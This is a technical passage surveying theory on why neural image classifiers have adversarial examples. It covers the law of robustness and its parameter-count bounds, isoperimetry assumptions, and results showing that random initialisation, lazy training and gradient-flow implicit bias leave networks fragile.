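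Ford and colleagues suggest checking proposed defences by measuring accuracy under noise, which is far easier than finding the worst perturbation. They tested several published ImageNet defences that had only made gradients useless to attackers, including JPEG compression and random resizing, and none improved accuracy under Gaussian noise. Failing this check is a reason to doubt a defence, but it doesn't prove the defence ineffective. Mądry and colleagues' MNIST network would also fail, although it really is robust to small L-infinity perturbations.

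## The argument that robustness requires far more parameters than fitting the data

Unlike these explanations of adversarial examples, a separate body of theory gives a lower limit on the size a network needs to avoid them when it fits noisy labels. Fitting n labels takes roughly n parameters, but under certain assumptions, fitting them with a smooth function takes roughly nd, where d is the number of input values. For CIFAR-10, d is 3,072, so a smooth fit takes roughly 3,072 times as many parameters.

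### The conjecture for two-layer networks

The idea began with Bubeck, Li and Nagaraj (2020), in *A law of robustness for two-layers neural networks*, who studied networks with a single hidden layer of k neurons:

$$f(x)=\sum_{\ell=1}^{k} a_\ell\,\psi(w_\ell\cdot x+b_\ell).$$

Here ψ is the activation function, for example ReLU, which returns its input if that is positive and zero otherwise. The data are n points drawn at random from a sphere of radius 1 in d dimensions, and a coin toss labels each point +1 or −1. They conjectured that, with high probability, every such network that fits all the labels satisfies

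$$\mathrm{Lip}(f)\ \ge\ c\,\sqrt{\frac{n}{k}},$$

where Lip(f) is the Lipschitz constant in the L2 norm and c is a fixed positive number.

In high dimensions, random points on the sphere almost always lie at least a distance of 1 apart, so a function can change between −1 and +1 from one point to another without becoming steep. The data therefore allow a smooth fit, but a small network may be unable to represent it.

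Earlier work had shown that about n/d neurons are enough to fit random labels on n points in d dimensions. For CIFAR-10's values of n and d, that is about 16 neurons. According to the conjecture, a network of this size would have a Lipschitz constant of order √d, or about 55. Reducing it to a small constant would take about n neurons, one for each of the 50,000 points. Each neuron has about d weights, so fitting the labels takes about n parameters, while fitting them with a small Lipschitz constant would take about nd.

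A network with one neuron per point is easy to construct. The neuron 10·ReLU(xᵢ·x − 0.9) equals 1 at the training point xᵢ and falls to zero before any other training point. The sum of these neurons, each multiplied by its point's label, fits every label with a Lipschitz constant of 10. This network memorises the points one at a time, but if the conjecture is right, no network with far fewer neurons can fit the labels as smoothly.

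Bubeck and colleagues proved the lower bound only in special cases, such as when n is about as large as d. They also proved a version that replaces the Lipschitz constant with a cruder quantity computed from the weight matrix. They built networks of intermediate width whose Lipschitz constant falls as neurons are added, though it scales with n/k (times a logarithm) rather than √(n/k). Their experiments with trained networks fit √(n/k) scaling at the two extremes of width. The steepest gradient they found at random points stayed roughly constant as d grew when k = n, but grew roughly in proportion to √d when k = 10n/d.

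### The universal law and its proof

Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, extended the idea to almost any model with p adjustable parameters, including deep networks. They assume that the labels contain noise. Let σ² be the variance of the label for a given image, averaged over images. A predictor that knew the true average label for every image would still have a mean squared error of about σ² on the training set. Any function with a lower training error must have fitted some of the noise. The law applies to such functions. With high probability, every f in the class satisfies

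$$\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\big(f(x_i)-y_i\big)^2\le\sigma^2-\eta\quad\Longrightarrow\quad \mathrm{Lip}(f)\ \gtrsim\ \frac{\eta}{\sigma}\sqrt{\frac{nd}{p}},$$

where η is how far the training error lies below the noise level, and the symbol ≳ hides constants and logarithms. A two-layer network has p ≈ kd, which turns √(nd/p) back into √(n/k).

The proof rests on isoperimetry. A data distribution has this property if, for every function f with Lipschitz constant L and every t ≥ 0,

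$$\Pr\big(|f(x)-\mathbb{E}f|\ge t\big)\ \le\ 2\exp\!\Big(-\frac{d\,t^2}{2cL^2}\Big),$$

where c is now a constant that describes the distribution. In words, a smooth function of many variables stays close to its average on nearly all inputs. Take d = 3,072, c = 1 and L = 10. Such a function differs from its average by 1 or more on fewer than one input in two million. Uniform distributions on spheres and cubes have the property, as do Gaussians, provided that their scale keeps a typical input at a length of about 1.

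For random labels of ±1, the argument goes as follows:

1. Fix one function f with Lipschitz constant L before drawing any data. Its average is either at most 0 or above 0. Suppose it is at most 0. To output +1 at an image, f must exceed its average by at least 1, and isoperimetry makes the probability of that at most about exp(−d/L²), leaving out constants.
2. About half the n images carry the label +1, and the draws are independent. The probability that f fits all of them is therefore at most about exp(−nd/L²).
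3. Now consider N such functions. The probability that at least one of them fits the data is at most N times as large, or exp(log N − nd/L²).
4. This probability is tiny unless log N is at least about nd/L².

A network that stores each of its p parameters in 32 bits can represent at most 2^(32p) different functions, so log N, where N is the number of functions, is at most about 22p. For parameters that vary continuously, Bubeck and Sellke lay a fine grid over the parameter space and show that every network behaves almost like one on the grid, so log N is again proportional to p, up to a logarithmic factor. Replacing log N with p in step 4 gives L ≥ √(nd/p).

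The full proof covers labels that are only partly random. A function whose training error is below the noise level must correlate with the noise in the training labels, but a function that is nearly constant on most inputs can hardly do so.

The bound is nearly the best possible in general. A sum of smooth bumps centred on the n training images fits any labels with a small Lipschitz constant, and storing the images and their labels takes n(d + 1) numbers. With fewer parameters, one can first project the images onto p/n random dimensions and place the bumps there, which gives a Lipschitz constant of about √(nd/p).

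The parameter count p in the law can account for weight sharing and sparsity. Each weight in a convolutional filter counts once, regardless of how many positions the filter is applied to. In a network where only s weights are nonzero, s replaces p, up to a logarithmic factor. Training a large smooth network and then pruning or distilling it into a small one therefore does not avoid the law, unless the large network is exponentially large.

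The effect of depth is less clear. The basic bound for a network with D layers is √(nd/(Dp)), which seems to favour deep networks over wide ones. But Bubeck and Sellke show that this advantage nearly disappears if the product of the layers' norms stays moderate, and many training methods are designed to keep it moderate.

### Numbers for real datasets

Without the constants and the noise terms, the ratio is easy to work out for two standard networks.

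| | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Training images n | 50,000 | 1.28 million |
| Input values d | 3,072 | 150,528 |
| nd | 1.5 × 10⁸ | 1.9 × 10¹¹ |
| Parameters p | 36.5 million (a large WideResNet) | 25.6 million (ResNet-50) |
| √(nd/p) | about 2 | about 87 |

A network would need about 154 million parameters for CIFAR-10, or 193 billion for ImageNet, to bring the ratio down to 1.

The two ratios are useful for comparing the datasets, but they do not predict how robust either network is, partly because of the constants in the proof. Bubeck and Sellke's theorem for finite classes divides nd by 10,000. With that factor and 32-bit parameters, the lower bound on the Lipschitz constant is below 0.2 for ResNet-50 on ImageNet, even under the most favourable noise. Any function that fits labels of +1 and −1 at two points no more than 2 apart already has a Lipschitz constant of at least 1.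 The theorem as proved therefore places no restriction on either network, and the law is of interest for how the bound scales.

Units are another reason. The law assumes inputs with a length of about 1, whereas a CIFAR-10 image with pixel values around 0.5 has a length of about 28. A Lipschitz constant of 2 on the rescaled images is therefore about 0.07 in ordinary pixel units. A function that steep could output 1 at an image and stay positive under every perturbation with an L2 norm below about 13. For ImageNet, the corresponding norm is about 2. Real networks fail under much smaller perturbations. Ford and colleagues, for example, found one of length 0.024 for their panda photograph. Even with all constants set to one, a shortage of parameters in this sense would explain only a small part of the fragility.

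Bubeck and Sellke compare their law with experiments on MNIST, in an analysis they call highly speculative. They replace the number of pixels with an effective dimension, since handwritten digits vary in far fewer than 784 independent ways, and assume it is between 15 and 150. With 60,000 training images, the law then requires between one and ten million parameters. In Mądry and colleagues' experiments, robust accuracy jumped from about 10% to about 90% at roughly 200,000 parameters and reached about 95% at 3 million. The old rule of one parameter per equation predicts tens of thousands. The law comes closer, although its tenfold range makes the prediction fairly easy to meet.

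For ImageNet, they use all 14 million images and an effective dimension of about a hundredth of the number of pixel values. This gives an estimate of 10¹⁰ to 10¹¹ parameters, whereas the networks researchers were training for robustness on ImageNet in 2021 had 10⁸ to 10⁹. They suggest that robust ImageNet networks may not exist yet simply because nobody has trained a large enough one.

That conclusion depends almost entirely on the effective dimension. Bubeck and Sellke also cite a published estimate of about 40 for ImageNet, which would require 560 million parameters for 14 million images, but only about 51 million for the usual 1.28 million images. Networks of that size already existed. Bubeck and Sellke reply that such estimates may be too low for this purpose, because data squeezed into a small region behave as if they had more dimensions. For instance, a d-dimensional sphere of radius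 r < 1 behaves as if its dimension were d/r². Nobody has measured the right value for photographs, so the law doesn't yet give a usable target for ImageNet.

The law differs from these experiments in other ways. Mądry and colleagues measured accuracy on test images under L-infinity attacks, while the law relates training error to smoothness in the L2 norm.

### Data without isoperimetry

Isoperimetry supplies the factor d, so the law would be much weaker if photographs lack the property. Photographs are obviously not distributed uniformly on a sphere, but Bubeck and Sellke argue that the assumption is broader than that. Their theorem allows a mixture of several isoperimetric distributions, such as one per class, as long as the number of components is small relative to n. It also covers data on a curved surface of lower dimension if the curvature is sufficiently positive, and d is then the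 dimension of that surface. It is unknown whether photographs meet any of these conditions.

Wu, Huang and Zhang (2023), in *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry*, dropped the isoperimetry assumption. They proved a lower bound of order √(n/p) for any distribution of inputs within a ball of radius 1. The proof follows the same steps but uses a general concentration inequality whose exponent lacks the factor d. They also proved a lower bound of order n^(1/d) for models with any number of parameters. This second bound holds because, if n points fill a d-dimensional ball, neighbours lie about n^(−1/d) apart, and a function that fits different noisy labels at neighbouring points has to be steep.

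The table shows each bound for the same two networks, again without constants. The bound in the second row comes from Bubeck and Sellke and assumes a Poincaré inequality, a weaker form of concentration.

| Assumption about the inputs | Lower bound | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Isoperimetry | √(nd/p) | 2.1 | 87 |
| Poincaré inequality | n√d/p | 0.08 | 19 |
| Any bounded distribution | √(n/p) | 0.04 | 0.22 |
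| Any bounded distribution, any model | n^(1/d) | 1.004 | 1.0001 |

Without some form of concentration, the bounds place no real restriction on either network. Wu and colleagues conclude that moderate over-parameterisation, with p of order n, may be enough for robust fitting. They note that researchers have robustly fitted CIFAR-10 with about a million parameters and ImageNet with 10 to 100 million. Their theorem is consistent with this conclusion, but a weaker lower bound does not prove that fewer parameters suffice. On isoperimetric data, the number of parameters required is still of order nd.

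They also say their result confirms the two-layer conjecture for networks with bounded weights. However, the conjecture is stated in terms of the number of neurons, k, while their bound of √(n/p) uses the number of parameters, p. A two-layer network has about kd parameters, so their bound becomes √(n/(kd)), which is weaker than the conjectured √(n/k) by a factor of √d.

The bound for all models would matter more if a small effective dimension could replace the number of pixels. With 60,000 images and 10 dimensions, n^(1/d) is about 3, and a larger network would not lower it. Wu and colleagues suggest that training on fewer images or padding the inputs with extra dimensions may sometimes help. But they also prove that, for some distributions, learning a smooth and accurate function takes a number of examples exponential in d. More data can therefore make a smooth fit harder to achieve even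 when good predictions require it.

Von Berg and colleagues used artificial data to test the role of isoperimetry. They trained four-layer networks of different widths to separate two classes of Gaussian points in 784 dimensions, then repeated this with more widely spread data. The average margin rose with width and levelled off for the tightly concentrated data, but for the widely spread data it rose and fell irregularly and was lower in the widest networks. This fits the theory, but the researchers say confirming it would require testing more widths and more complex datasets.

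### Networks with very large weights

The counting step also needs a limit on the size of the weights. A single real number has infinitely many digits, so one parameter could in principle encode a huge number of functions. The number of parameters would then not limit how many functions the class contains.

Bubeck and Sellke show that, from depth three onwards, the law can fail if a parameter can vary over a large enough range. They construct a three-layer network in which only one parameter varies, over a range of size 2^(2^d). Every setting gives a function with a Lipschitz constant of at most order d^(3/2). For any number n of random points up to 2^d/100, some setting fits at least three quarters of the random labels. With one parameter (p = 1), the law would require a Lipschitz constant of order √(nd), which is exponentially large in d when n is near this limit. They prove that the activation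 function used in the construction exists but cannot write it down, and they leave open whether ReLU networks can do the same.

For two layers, the conjecture of 2020 places no limit on the weights, and it stayed open in that form. Shmalo (2026), in *A Law of Robustness for Two-Layer Neural Networks with Arbitrary Weights*, a preprint from July, offers a proof for ReLU and all other continuous piecewise-linear activations, up to a logarithm:

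$$\mathrm{Lip}(f)\ \ge\ c\,\sqrt{\frac{n}{k\,\log(C\,k\,n\,d)}}.$$

The proof counts the functions themselves instead of their parameters. Each ReLU neuron bends the function along a hyperplane. Neurons that share a hyperplane can have large weights that nearly cancel, as in 1,000·ReLU(t) − 999·ReLU(t), which equals ReLU(t). Shmalo therefore first merges all neurons that bend the function along the same hyperplane. The remaining bends lie in different places, so they can't cancel each other. Crossing a bend changes the slope by the size of its merged weight. If the function has Lipschitz constant L, its slope in any direction lies between −L and L, so the change is at most 2L. The Lipschitz bound therefore limits the merged weights, however large the original weights were, and the counting argument works again.

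The method depends on sharp bends, so it does not work for smooth activations. It also fails in two dimensions for data on a circle, where each bend meets the circle only at isolated points. Apart from these cases and the logarithm, the proof would settle the conjecture for the most common kind of two-layer network.

In practice, the assumption of bounded weights seems the least troubling of the four. Real networks store their parameters with finite precision, and p parameters of 32 bits each have at most 2^(32p) possible settings. Bubeck and Sellke's theorem for finite classes therefore applies without any further limit on the weights. Their counterexample needs far more digits than any computer could store.

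### Clean labels

If the labels contain no noise, then σ² = 0, no function can have a training error below the noise level, and the law applies to no function. A better proof could not remove this limitation, because a lower bound that depended only on n, d and p would be false. If the true rule is linear and all the labels follow it, for example, a linear model with d parameters can fit any number of examples and be perfectly smooth.

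Bubeck and Sellke suggest treating σ² as the hard part of the problem, meaning the test error that reasonably good models still have, which is a couple of per cent for MNIST. They believe a version of the law may hold without noise, but proving it would require analysing what training algorithms do, not only which functions a network can represent.

Wu and colleagues cite a finding that about 3.3% of labels in the most-cited datasets are wrong. This much noise weakens the bound but doesn't remove it. If labels of ±1 are flipped with probability 0.033, their variance is 4 × 0.033 × 0.967 ≈ 0.13, so σ is about 0.36. Since η can't exceed σ², the factor η/σ is at most 0.36. The ratio falls from 2.1 to about 0.7 for CIFAR-10 and from 87 to about 31 for ImageNet.

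The law also applies only to networks that fit the noise in their training labels. A small network can be smooth if it ignores the wrong labels or if training stops when its error reaches the noise level. Bubeck and Sellke mention early stopping as a possible way to avoid the need for a large network. The law therefore does not give a minimum size for robust classifiers in general.

### Average margin in place of the Lipschitz constant

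The last objection is to measuring robustness by the Lipschitz constant, which changes when a network's scores are rescaled even though its decisions stay the same. The universal law avoids this problem only by requiring the outputs to match labels of ±1 in squared error, which fixes their scale, whereas a classifier just has to give the right class the highest score.

The Lipschitz constant also measures a function's steepest slope anywhere, which may occur far from any real image. Bubeck and Sellke note that a function can fit the data even if its squared gradient is exponentially small on average. Smoothness in that average sense does not require extra parameters. Smoothness measured by the Barron norm, which applies to two-layer networks, does not require them either, because the best smoothness and the smallest network size can be achieved together.

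An earlier result, cited by Bubeck and Sellke, does not use the Lipschitz constant. Gao and colleagues (2019) proved that if a class of functions can robustly fit every possible labelling of well-separated points, its VC dimension (the largest number of points it can label in every possible way) must be at least of order nd. This supports the factor d, but only for classes that can robustly fit even the worst labelling of the worst set of such points.

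Von Berg and colleagues replace the Lipschitz constant with the expected margin, which they call class stability:

$$S(f)=\mathbb{E}\big[\text{margin}(x)\big].$$

Here the margin is an L2 distance between images, so rescaling the scores has no effect. They assume isoperimetric data and a finite class of N classifiers, and they write p for log N. They also assume that even the best classifier in the class makes some errors on new data, which plays the role of label noise. If a classifier's training error is lower than that minimum by at least η, then with high probability

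$$S(f)\ \lesssim\ \frac{1}{\eta}\sqrt{\frac{p}{nd}},$$

apart from a term of order 1/√d. A classifier with p ≈ n that fits noisy labels must therefore have an average margin of order 1/√d, and a large average margin requires p ≈ nd. The proof uses the signed distance to the decision boundary, which is positive on one side and negative on the other. This distance never changes faster than the input moves, so its Lipschitz constant is 1 and isoperimetry applies to it, even though the classifier itself jumps between classes.

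The result is stronger than the original law in one respect, because a small average margin means that typical images lie close to the decision boundary, whereas a large Lipschitz constant may only mean that the function is steep in one small region.

When the parameters are continuous, a grid over them no longer covers all the classifiers, because two almost identical score functions can classify inputs differently. For example, the scores w·tanh(x) with w = 0.001 and w = −0.001 assign opposite classes to nearly every x. For such classes of functions, von Berg and colleagues instead bound the average score gap divided by the Lipschitz constant of the scores, which they call normalised co-stability. This quantity is never larger than the average margin, so an upper limit on it does not limit the average margin. The theorem for continuous parameters is therefore weaker than the one for finite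 classes.

They also measured how the average margin changes with width in fully connected networks with four or eight hidden layers and widths from 128 to 2,048, trained on MNIST and CIFAR-10, and in convolutional networks with widths from 128 to 1,024, trained on CIFAR-10. They aimed for at least 99% training accuracy, excluded the narrowest eight-layer fully connected network on CIFAR-10, which fell short, and repeated every run with five random seeds. They estimated each test image's margin as the smallest perturbation found by several L2 attacks. The average margin rose with width and then levelled off. Unlike ordinary weight norms, it followed the same trend as test accuracy. On MNIST, the margin also grew with width in networks whose neurons output only 0 or 1, so the effect does not seem to require smooth scores.

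However, the CIFAR-10 networks classified only about 50% of test images correctly, while standard networks exceed 95%. A wide margin around a wrong answer also counts as stability, and about half the measured margins are around wrong answers. Von Berg and colleagues reply that the comparison still makes sense relative to the best classifier of the same type, but the comparison may not carry over to accurate networks.

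The attacks also make the measured margins uncertain. When no attack succeeded within an L2 distance of 2, von Berg and colleagues recorded a margin of 2, and this happened mostly in the largest networks. They consider the resulting averages conservative because the true margin could be larger. But it could also be smaller, and if gradient masking makes attacks fail more often on wide networks, part of the apparent increase in margin is an artefact.

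### Robust test error

The law concerns training error and smoothness, but users care about accuracy on new images under attack. Bubeck and Sellke called connecting the two a "fantastic open problem", and More, Das and colleagues (2026) tried to solve it in *Does Order Matter*.

They start from a simple inequality. Suppose that a function with Lipschitz constant L has a clean training error of R, measured as mean squared error. A perturbation of L2 norm ε can change the output by at most Lε, so the training error under attack is at most (√R + Lε)². On new data, no function can have an error below the noise level σ², with or without an attack. The difference between test and training error under attack is therefore at least

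$$\sigma^2-\big(\sqrt{R}+L\varepsilon\big)^2.$$

With σ² = 0.25, R = 0, L = 1 and ε = 0.1, the difference is at least 0.24. A smooth function that has memorised noisy labels does much worse under attack on new images than on its training images. Most of this difference comes from the memorised noise and would exist without any attack.

More and colleagues then work out how complex a class of functions must be to produce such a difference, and use this to derive a lower bound on L. For the whole class of smooth functions, the bound is of order n^(1/d), as Wu and colleagues had found. For the subset with small error under attack, the bound also depends on ε. It is still of order n^(1/d) as ε approaches zero, but for a fixed ε it levels off as n grows, at a value roughly proportional to 1/ε.

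These bounds do not depend directly on p, the number of parameters, which More and colleagues say enters only through a further assumption such as isoperimetry. They report no experiments, and they use squared error, whereas robust classifiers are usually trained with cross-entropy. Their work connects memorised noise, smoothness and error under attack, but gives no reason to expect a larger network to have lower robust test error.

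### Necessary and sufficient size

All the laws in this section are lower bounds. They rule out smooth fits by small networks under their stated conditions, and the bump construction proves that a smooth fit with about nd parameters exists. Neither result implies that a trained network of that size will be smooth.

Von Berg and colleagues cite Bombari, Kiyani and Mondelli (2023), who studied this question for regression in two simplified models. In a random-features model, where training adjusts only the output weights, over-parameterisation was not enough for a small Lipschitz constant. It was enough in the neural tangent kernel (NTK) regime, also called lazy training, where the weights of a very wide network barely move during training, so the network behaves like a linear model in fixed features. Extra parameters can therefore make one model smooth but not another with the same number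 of parameters. In a deep network, smoothness also depends on which function gradient descent finds among the many that fit the data.

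## The argument that training leaves large networks fragile

Gradient descent may produce a fragile network even when a robust network of the same size would also fit the data. A training method tends to favour some of the solutions that fit the data over others, and this tendency is called its implicit bias. If that bias favours fragile networks, extra parameters can make a robust solution available without making training any more likely to find it.

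Some of the theorems below scale inputs to length 1 and others to length √d, so perturbations are easiest to compare as a fraction of the input's length. Lengths are L2 norms unless stated otherwise.

### Networks with random weights

Networks already have adversarial examples at random initialisation, before any training. A linear classifier shows why. If its weight vector w points in a random direction, the terms of the score w·x mostly cancel, so the score is typically only about ‖w‖‖x‖/√d in size, where d is the number of input dimensions. The distance from x to the decision boundary is |w·x|/‖w‖, which is then about ‖x‖/√d, or 1/55 of ‖x‖ for CIFAR-10.

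Daniely and Schacham (2020) proved almost the same result for random ReLU networks in which each layer is much narrower than the one before (*Most ReLU Networks Suffer from $\ell^2$ Adversarial Perturbations*). For any fixed input x, with probability approaching one as the input dimension d grows, following the gradient for a distance of about ‖x‖/√d, times a logarithmic factor, flips the sign of the output. If x has length √d, the output is at most about √(log d) and the gradient's length stays above a positive constant near x, so a path of length about √(log d) is enough to change the sign. The gradient does not vanish because a random matrix that maps a wide layer to a much narrower one still reaches every direction of the narrow layer after ReLU has switched off many of its inputs.

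The theorem assumes nothing about the data, so it also covers tasks for which a robust classifier exists. In a small experiment, Daniely and Schacham also trained networks of two to eight layers to separate odd from even MNIST digits. With the images scaled to length 28, they found adversarial examples a few units from most of the 1,000 images they tried.

*Adversarial Examples in Multi-Layer Random ReLU Networks* (Bartlett, Bubeck and Cherapanamjeri, 2021) removed the condition that layers must shrink. The proof covers any fixed depth and a large range of widths, and relies on the network being almost linear in a fairly large region around x. The perturbation is again of order ‖x‖/√d, but the constant in the bound grows exponentially with depth. If the depth grows as a power of d, a random network has no adversarial examples because its output is nearly the same for every input, which also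 makes it useless as a classifier. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) continues this work for convolutional networks.

A random network classifies no better than chance, however, so these theorems do not explain why accurate networks fail.

### Lazy training

Wang, Mianjy and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Robustness is at Odds with Lazy Training*, extended the argument to lazily trained networks. Their network has m hidden neurons and computes

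$$f(x)=\frac{1}{\sqrt m}\sum_{s=1}^{m}a_s\,\mathrm{ReLU}(w_s\cdot x),$$

where each a_s is a fixed random sign, each w_s starts as a standard Gaussian vector, and inputs have length 1. They count training as lazy if no w_s moves further than C/√m from its start, for some constant C.

For any given x, with high probability, a single gradient step with length of order 1/√d flips the prediction of every network in this region. If perturbations of about that size times a logarithmic factor are allowed, the robust error is at least 90% on any data distribution. This holds however the weights reached the region, so adversarial training also fails if it keeps them there.

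In the proof, the output at x is of order 1, the gradient has a length of at least √d/4, and the gradient changes by much less than √d within the distance the attacker can move x. A step of length about 1/√d therefore changes the output by about 1, enough to flip its sign. Lazy training switches only about √m of the m neurons on or off, so it barely alters the gradient, and nearly all of the gradient's length comes from the random initial weights.

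The result therefore depends on the network's initialisation. Some analyses of lazy training use two identical sub-networks whose outputs cancel, so the function is zero before training. The steep initial gradients then cancel too, and this proof no longer works. This may partly explain why Bombari, Kiyani and Mondelli found that extra parameters were enough for a small Lipschitz constant in the NTK regime.

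The theorem also requires a width between d^2.4 and a constant times exp(d^0.24). If that constant is 1, no width satisfies both limits until d exceeds about three million, far more than the number of pixel values in a standard ImageNet image. For MNIST, the lower limit would be almost nine million neurons and the upper limit about 140. The theorem therefore concerns very large d, and its relevance to ordinary images depends on the experiments.

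The experiments used MNIST images of 0 and 1, resized to between 25 and 784 pixels, and networks with 1,000 to 100,000 hidden neurons. Wang and colleagues stopped training if any neuron left the lazy region, and every network still had a test error below 1%. The smallest perturbation that flipped a prediction shrank roughly in proportion to 1/√d, as predicted, where d is the number of pixels. When networks with 1,000 hidden neurons were adversarially trained, their robust accuracy fell to zero once the perturbation was slightly longer than 5/√d, which is 0.18 for full-sized digits.

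They then kept the input dimension d at 784 and the perturbation at 0.2, but let the weights move further. Once each neuron's weights could move by slightly more than 25/√m, where m is the number of neurons, adversarial training produced networks that PGD could not fool at all. For m = 1,000 this limit is 0.79, while the initial weight vectors have a length of about 28. Moving the weights by about 3% of their initial length was therefore enough to restore robustness at the same width, so lazy training caused the fragility here, not the number of neurons.

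### Gradient flow and the maximum margin

A different theorem describes where training ends when the weights are free to move. Gradient flow is gradient descent with infinitely small steps. Take a two-layer ReLU network, labels y_i of ±1, and the logistic or exponential loss. Lyu and Li, and independently Ji and Telgarsky, showed that once the training loss is low enough, the direction of the weight vector θ converges to a solution of the first-order optimality conditions (the KKT conditions) for

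$$\min_\theta\ \tfrac12\|\theta\|^2\quad\text{subject to}\quad y_i f_\theta(x_i)\ge 1\ \text{ for every } i.$$

Training tends towards small weights that still give every training example a score of at least 1 on the correct side. Researchers call this margin maximisation, where the margin is a score relative to the size of the weights, not a distance between images. The two are equivalent for a linear classifier but can conflict for a ReLU network.

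Vardi, Yehudai and Shamir (2022), in *Gradient Methods Provably Converge to Non-Robust Networks*, give an example with d training points at right angles to each other, each of length √d, half of them labelled +1 and half −1. Let d = 10,000, so that each point has length 100. One network that fits them has a neuron for each point, which contributes

$$y_i\,\mathrm{ReLU}\!\left(\frac{2\,x_i\cdot x}{d}-1\right).$$

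At x_i, only the i-th neuron is active, and the others stay off unless the input moves by at least 50. No perturbation shorter than 50 can flip a prediction.

Halving the input weights and removing the −1 gives neurons that contribute y_i ReLU(x_i·x/d). This network also fits every label with a score of exactly 1, and its squared weight norm is 10,001 instead of 20,004, so margin maximisation favours it. But at x_i, every other neuron is now exactly at its threshold. Moving the input slightly towards all 5,000 points of the opposite class therefore activates all of their neurons. Such a perturbation, of length 2.8, changes the score from 1 to −1.

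Vardi and colleagues prove that this happens more generally. They assume n training points of length √d, with a share of at least c in each class. If q is the largest |x_i·x_j| between two different points, n can be at most (d+1)/(3(q+1)). Every two-layer ReLU network that satisfies the KKT conditions, whatever its width, then misclassifies every training point after a perturbation proportional to

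$$z=\sum_i y_i x_i,\qquad\text{with a length of order }\ \frac1c\sqrt{\frac dn}.$$

The attacker subtracts this vector from positive examples and adds it to negative ones. Its length relative to the inputs is of order 1/√n. When the points are almost orthogonal and n is proportional to d, this harmful perturbation has constant length, however large d becomes. For random points on the sphere, the theorem applies to only about √d points, and the perturbation has a length of about d^(1/4). A robust network with n neurons also exists, and flipping its predictions takes a perturbation whose length is a fixed fraction of the input's.

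The proof relies on the KKT conditions, under which each neuron's weights are a weighted sum of training points. The sum adds positive examples and subtracts negative ones for neurons that raise the score, and does the reverse for neurons that lower it. Moving a positive example against the direction z therefore never increases the input to a score-raising neuron and always increases the input to every score-lowering one. The first part of the perturbation brings the score-lowering neurons to their thresholds, and the rest reduces the score by at least 2.

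In experiments with random points and labels, Vardi and colleagues found that the same kind of perturbation worked on much larger training sets than the theorem allows, with up to d^1.5 examples in d = 100 to 1,000 dimensions. At least 92% of the examples had nearly the smallest score in the training set, and one short perturbation flipped all of these. With n = d, widening the network from 100 to 8,000 neurons barely changed the perturbation length required. They had to train to a loss below 10⁻³⁰ to get close to the KKT conditions, much further than people train in practice.

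The theorem applies only to training points and requires fewer examples than dimensions. Frei, Vardi and colleagues (2023), in *The Double-Edged Sword of Implicit Bias*, removed both restrictions by assuming clustered data. Their inputs come from K Gaussian clusters, whose centres have length √d and whose noise has a standard deviation of at most 1 in each direction. All examples in a cluster share a label. The centres must be nearly orthogonal, and the correlations between them must be weaker when there are more clusters. The number of training examples must exceed K by a logarithmic factor but has no upper limit.

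Under these conditions, gradient flow leads to a network that classifies new examples accurately, even if it has far more parameters than training examples. However, a perturbation much shorter than √d flips its predictions on new examples, even though some two-layer network withstands perturbations of order √d. Replacing the n training points in the earlier formula with K cluster centres suggests that the perturbation's length is of order √(d/K). The perturbation depends only on the data distribution, so the same one works on many inputs and on separately trained networks. Researchers have often observed such universal and transferable perturbations in practice.

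Min and Vidal (2024), in *Can Implicit Bias Imply Adversarial Robustness?*, show that this fragility depends on the activation function. They study the same kind of clustered data but use a polynomial ReLU, which raises a neuron's positive input to a power. They prove that, with this change, gradient flow leads to a two-layer network that is accurate and robust.

The example with 10,000 orthogonal points suggests why. The perturbation of length 2.8 switches on 5,000 neurons at a level of 0.0004 each, which adds up to 2. If each neuron squares its output, the total is only 0.0008, and the prediction stays the same. With squaring, the shortest perturbation that flips a prediction has length √(d/2), or about 71. That is half the distance between two training points, so no classifier could protect both points of an opposite-class pair against longer perturbations. The fragility that Vardi, Frei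 and their colleagues proved therefore depends on the combination of ReLU, the data and the training method. Most practical networks use ReLU or something similar, but they also have more layers than the networks that either side's theorems cover.

### Linear models under two norms

In simpler models, researchers can calculate how error under attack changes with size, and the result depends heavily on the norm used to limit the attack. For example, a linear model with p weights, all equal to 1/√p, has a weight vector with an L2 norm of 1 and an L1 norm (the sum of absolute values) of √p. An attacker with an L2 budget of ε can change the output by at most ε‖w‖₂ = ε, while an attacker with an L-infinity budget of ε can change it by at most ε‖w‖₁ = ε√p.

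In regression, the attacker adds this change to the existing error. If a prediction is already off by e, the worst squared error under attack is (|e| + ε‖w‖)², with the L2 or L1 norm of w as appropriate. For e = 0.1 and ε = 0.01, this gives:

| Weights p | Output change, L2 attack | Squared error, L2 attack | Output change, L-infinity attack | Squared error, L-infinity attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
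| 100 | 0.01 | 0.012 | 0.1 | 0.04 |
| 10,000 | 0.01 | 0.012 | 1 | 1.21 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.01 | 0.012 | 10 | 102 |

All these models have the same squared error of 0.01 without an attack, so clean error gives no warning of the problem.

Ribeiro and Schön (2023) use this relationship between the norm and the error to study trained linear models in *Overparameterized Linear Regression under Adversarial Attacks*. They find that adding features can make a model either more robust or more brittle. In some settings, error under attack follows a double-descent curve, as clean error does. In others, clean error goes to zero as features are added, while error under attack grows without limit because the norm of the weights keeps growing.

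Training for a small L2 norm can still leave a network fragile. Adding features to a model that already fits its data cannot raise the smallest L2 norm among all solutions, because the old solution still fits with zero weight on the new features. But the solution with the smallest L2 norm usually spreads its weight over many features, which can raise the L1 norm. This training can therefore improve robustness to L2 attacks while reducing robustness to L-infinity attacks.

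The analogy between linear models and image classifiers has a flaw. In a linear model, each new parameter comes with a new input that the attacker can change, but widening a network adds parameters without adding pixels to the image.

### Random features, width, depth and initialisation

Random-features models avoid this problem because one can widen their random first layer without changing the input. Hassani and Javanmard (2024), in *The Curse of Overparametrization in Adversarial Training*, analysed regression with such models, using adversarial training for the output weights. They derived an exact formula for error under attack in the limit where the number of examples, the input dimension and the number of parameters grow in proportion. Strong over-parameterisation can increase this error, even though training used perturbed inputs.

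Bombari and colleagues found that extra parameters do not make a random-features model smooth. Training cannot change this model's first layer, so it can only reweight features that are already sensitive to small perturbations. Ordinary networks can also learn new features, so the result may not carry over to them.

Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2022) reached a more favourable conclusion about width in *Robustness in Deep Learning*. They measured average-case robustness by how much the output is expected to change when the input moves to a random nearby point. By this measure, widening a network makes it less robust while it is under-parameterised and more robust once it is over-parameterised. They also found that width helps two-layer ReLU networks outside the lazy regime.

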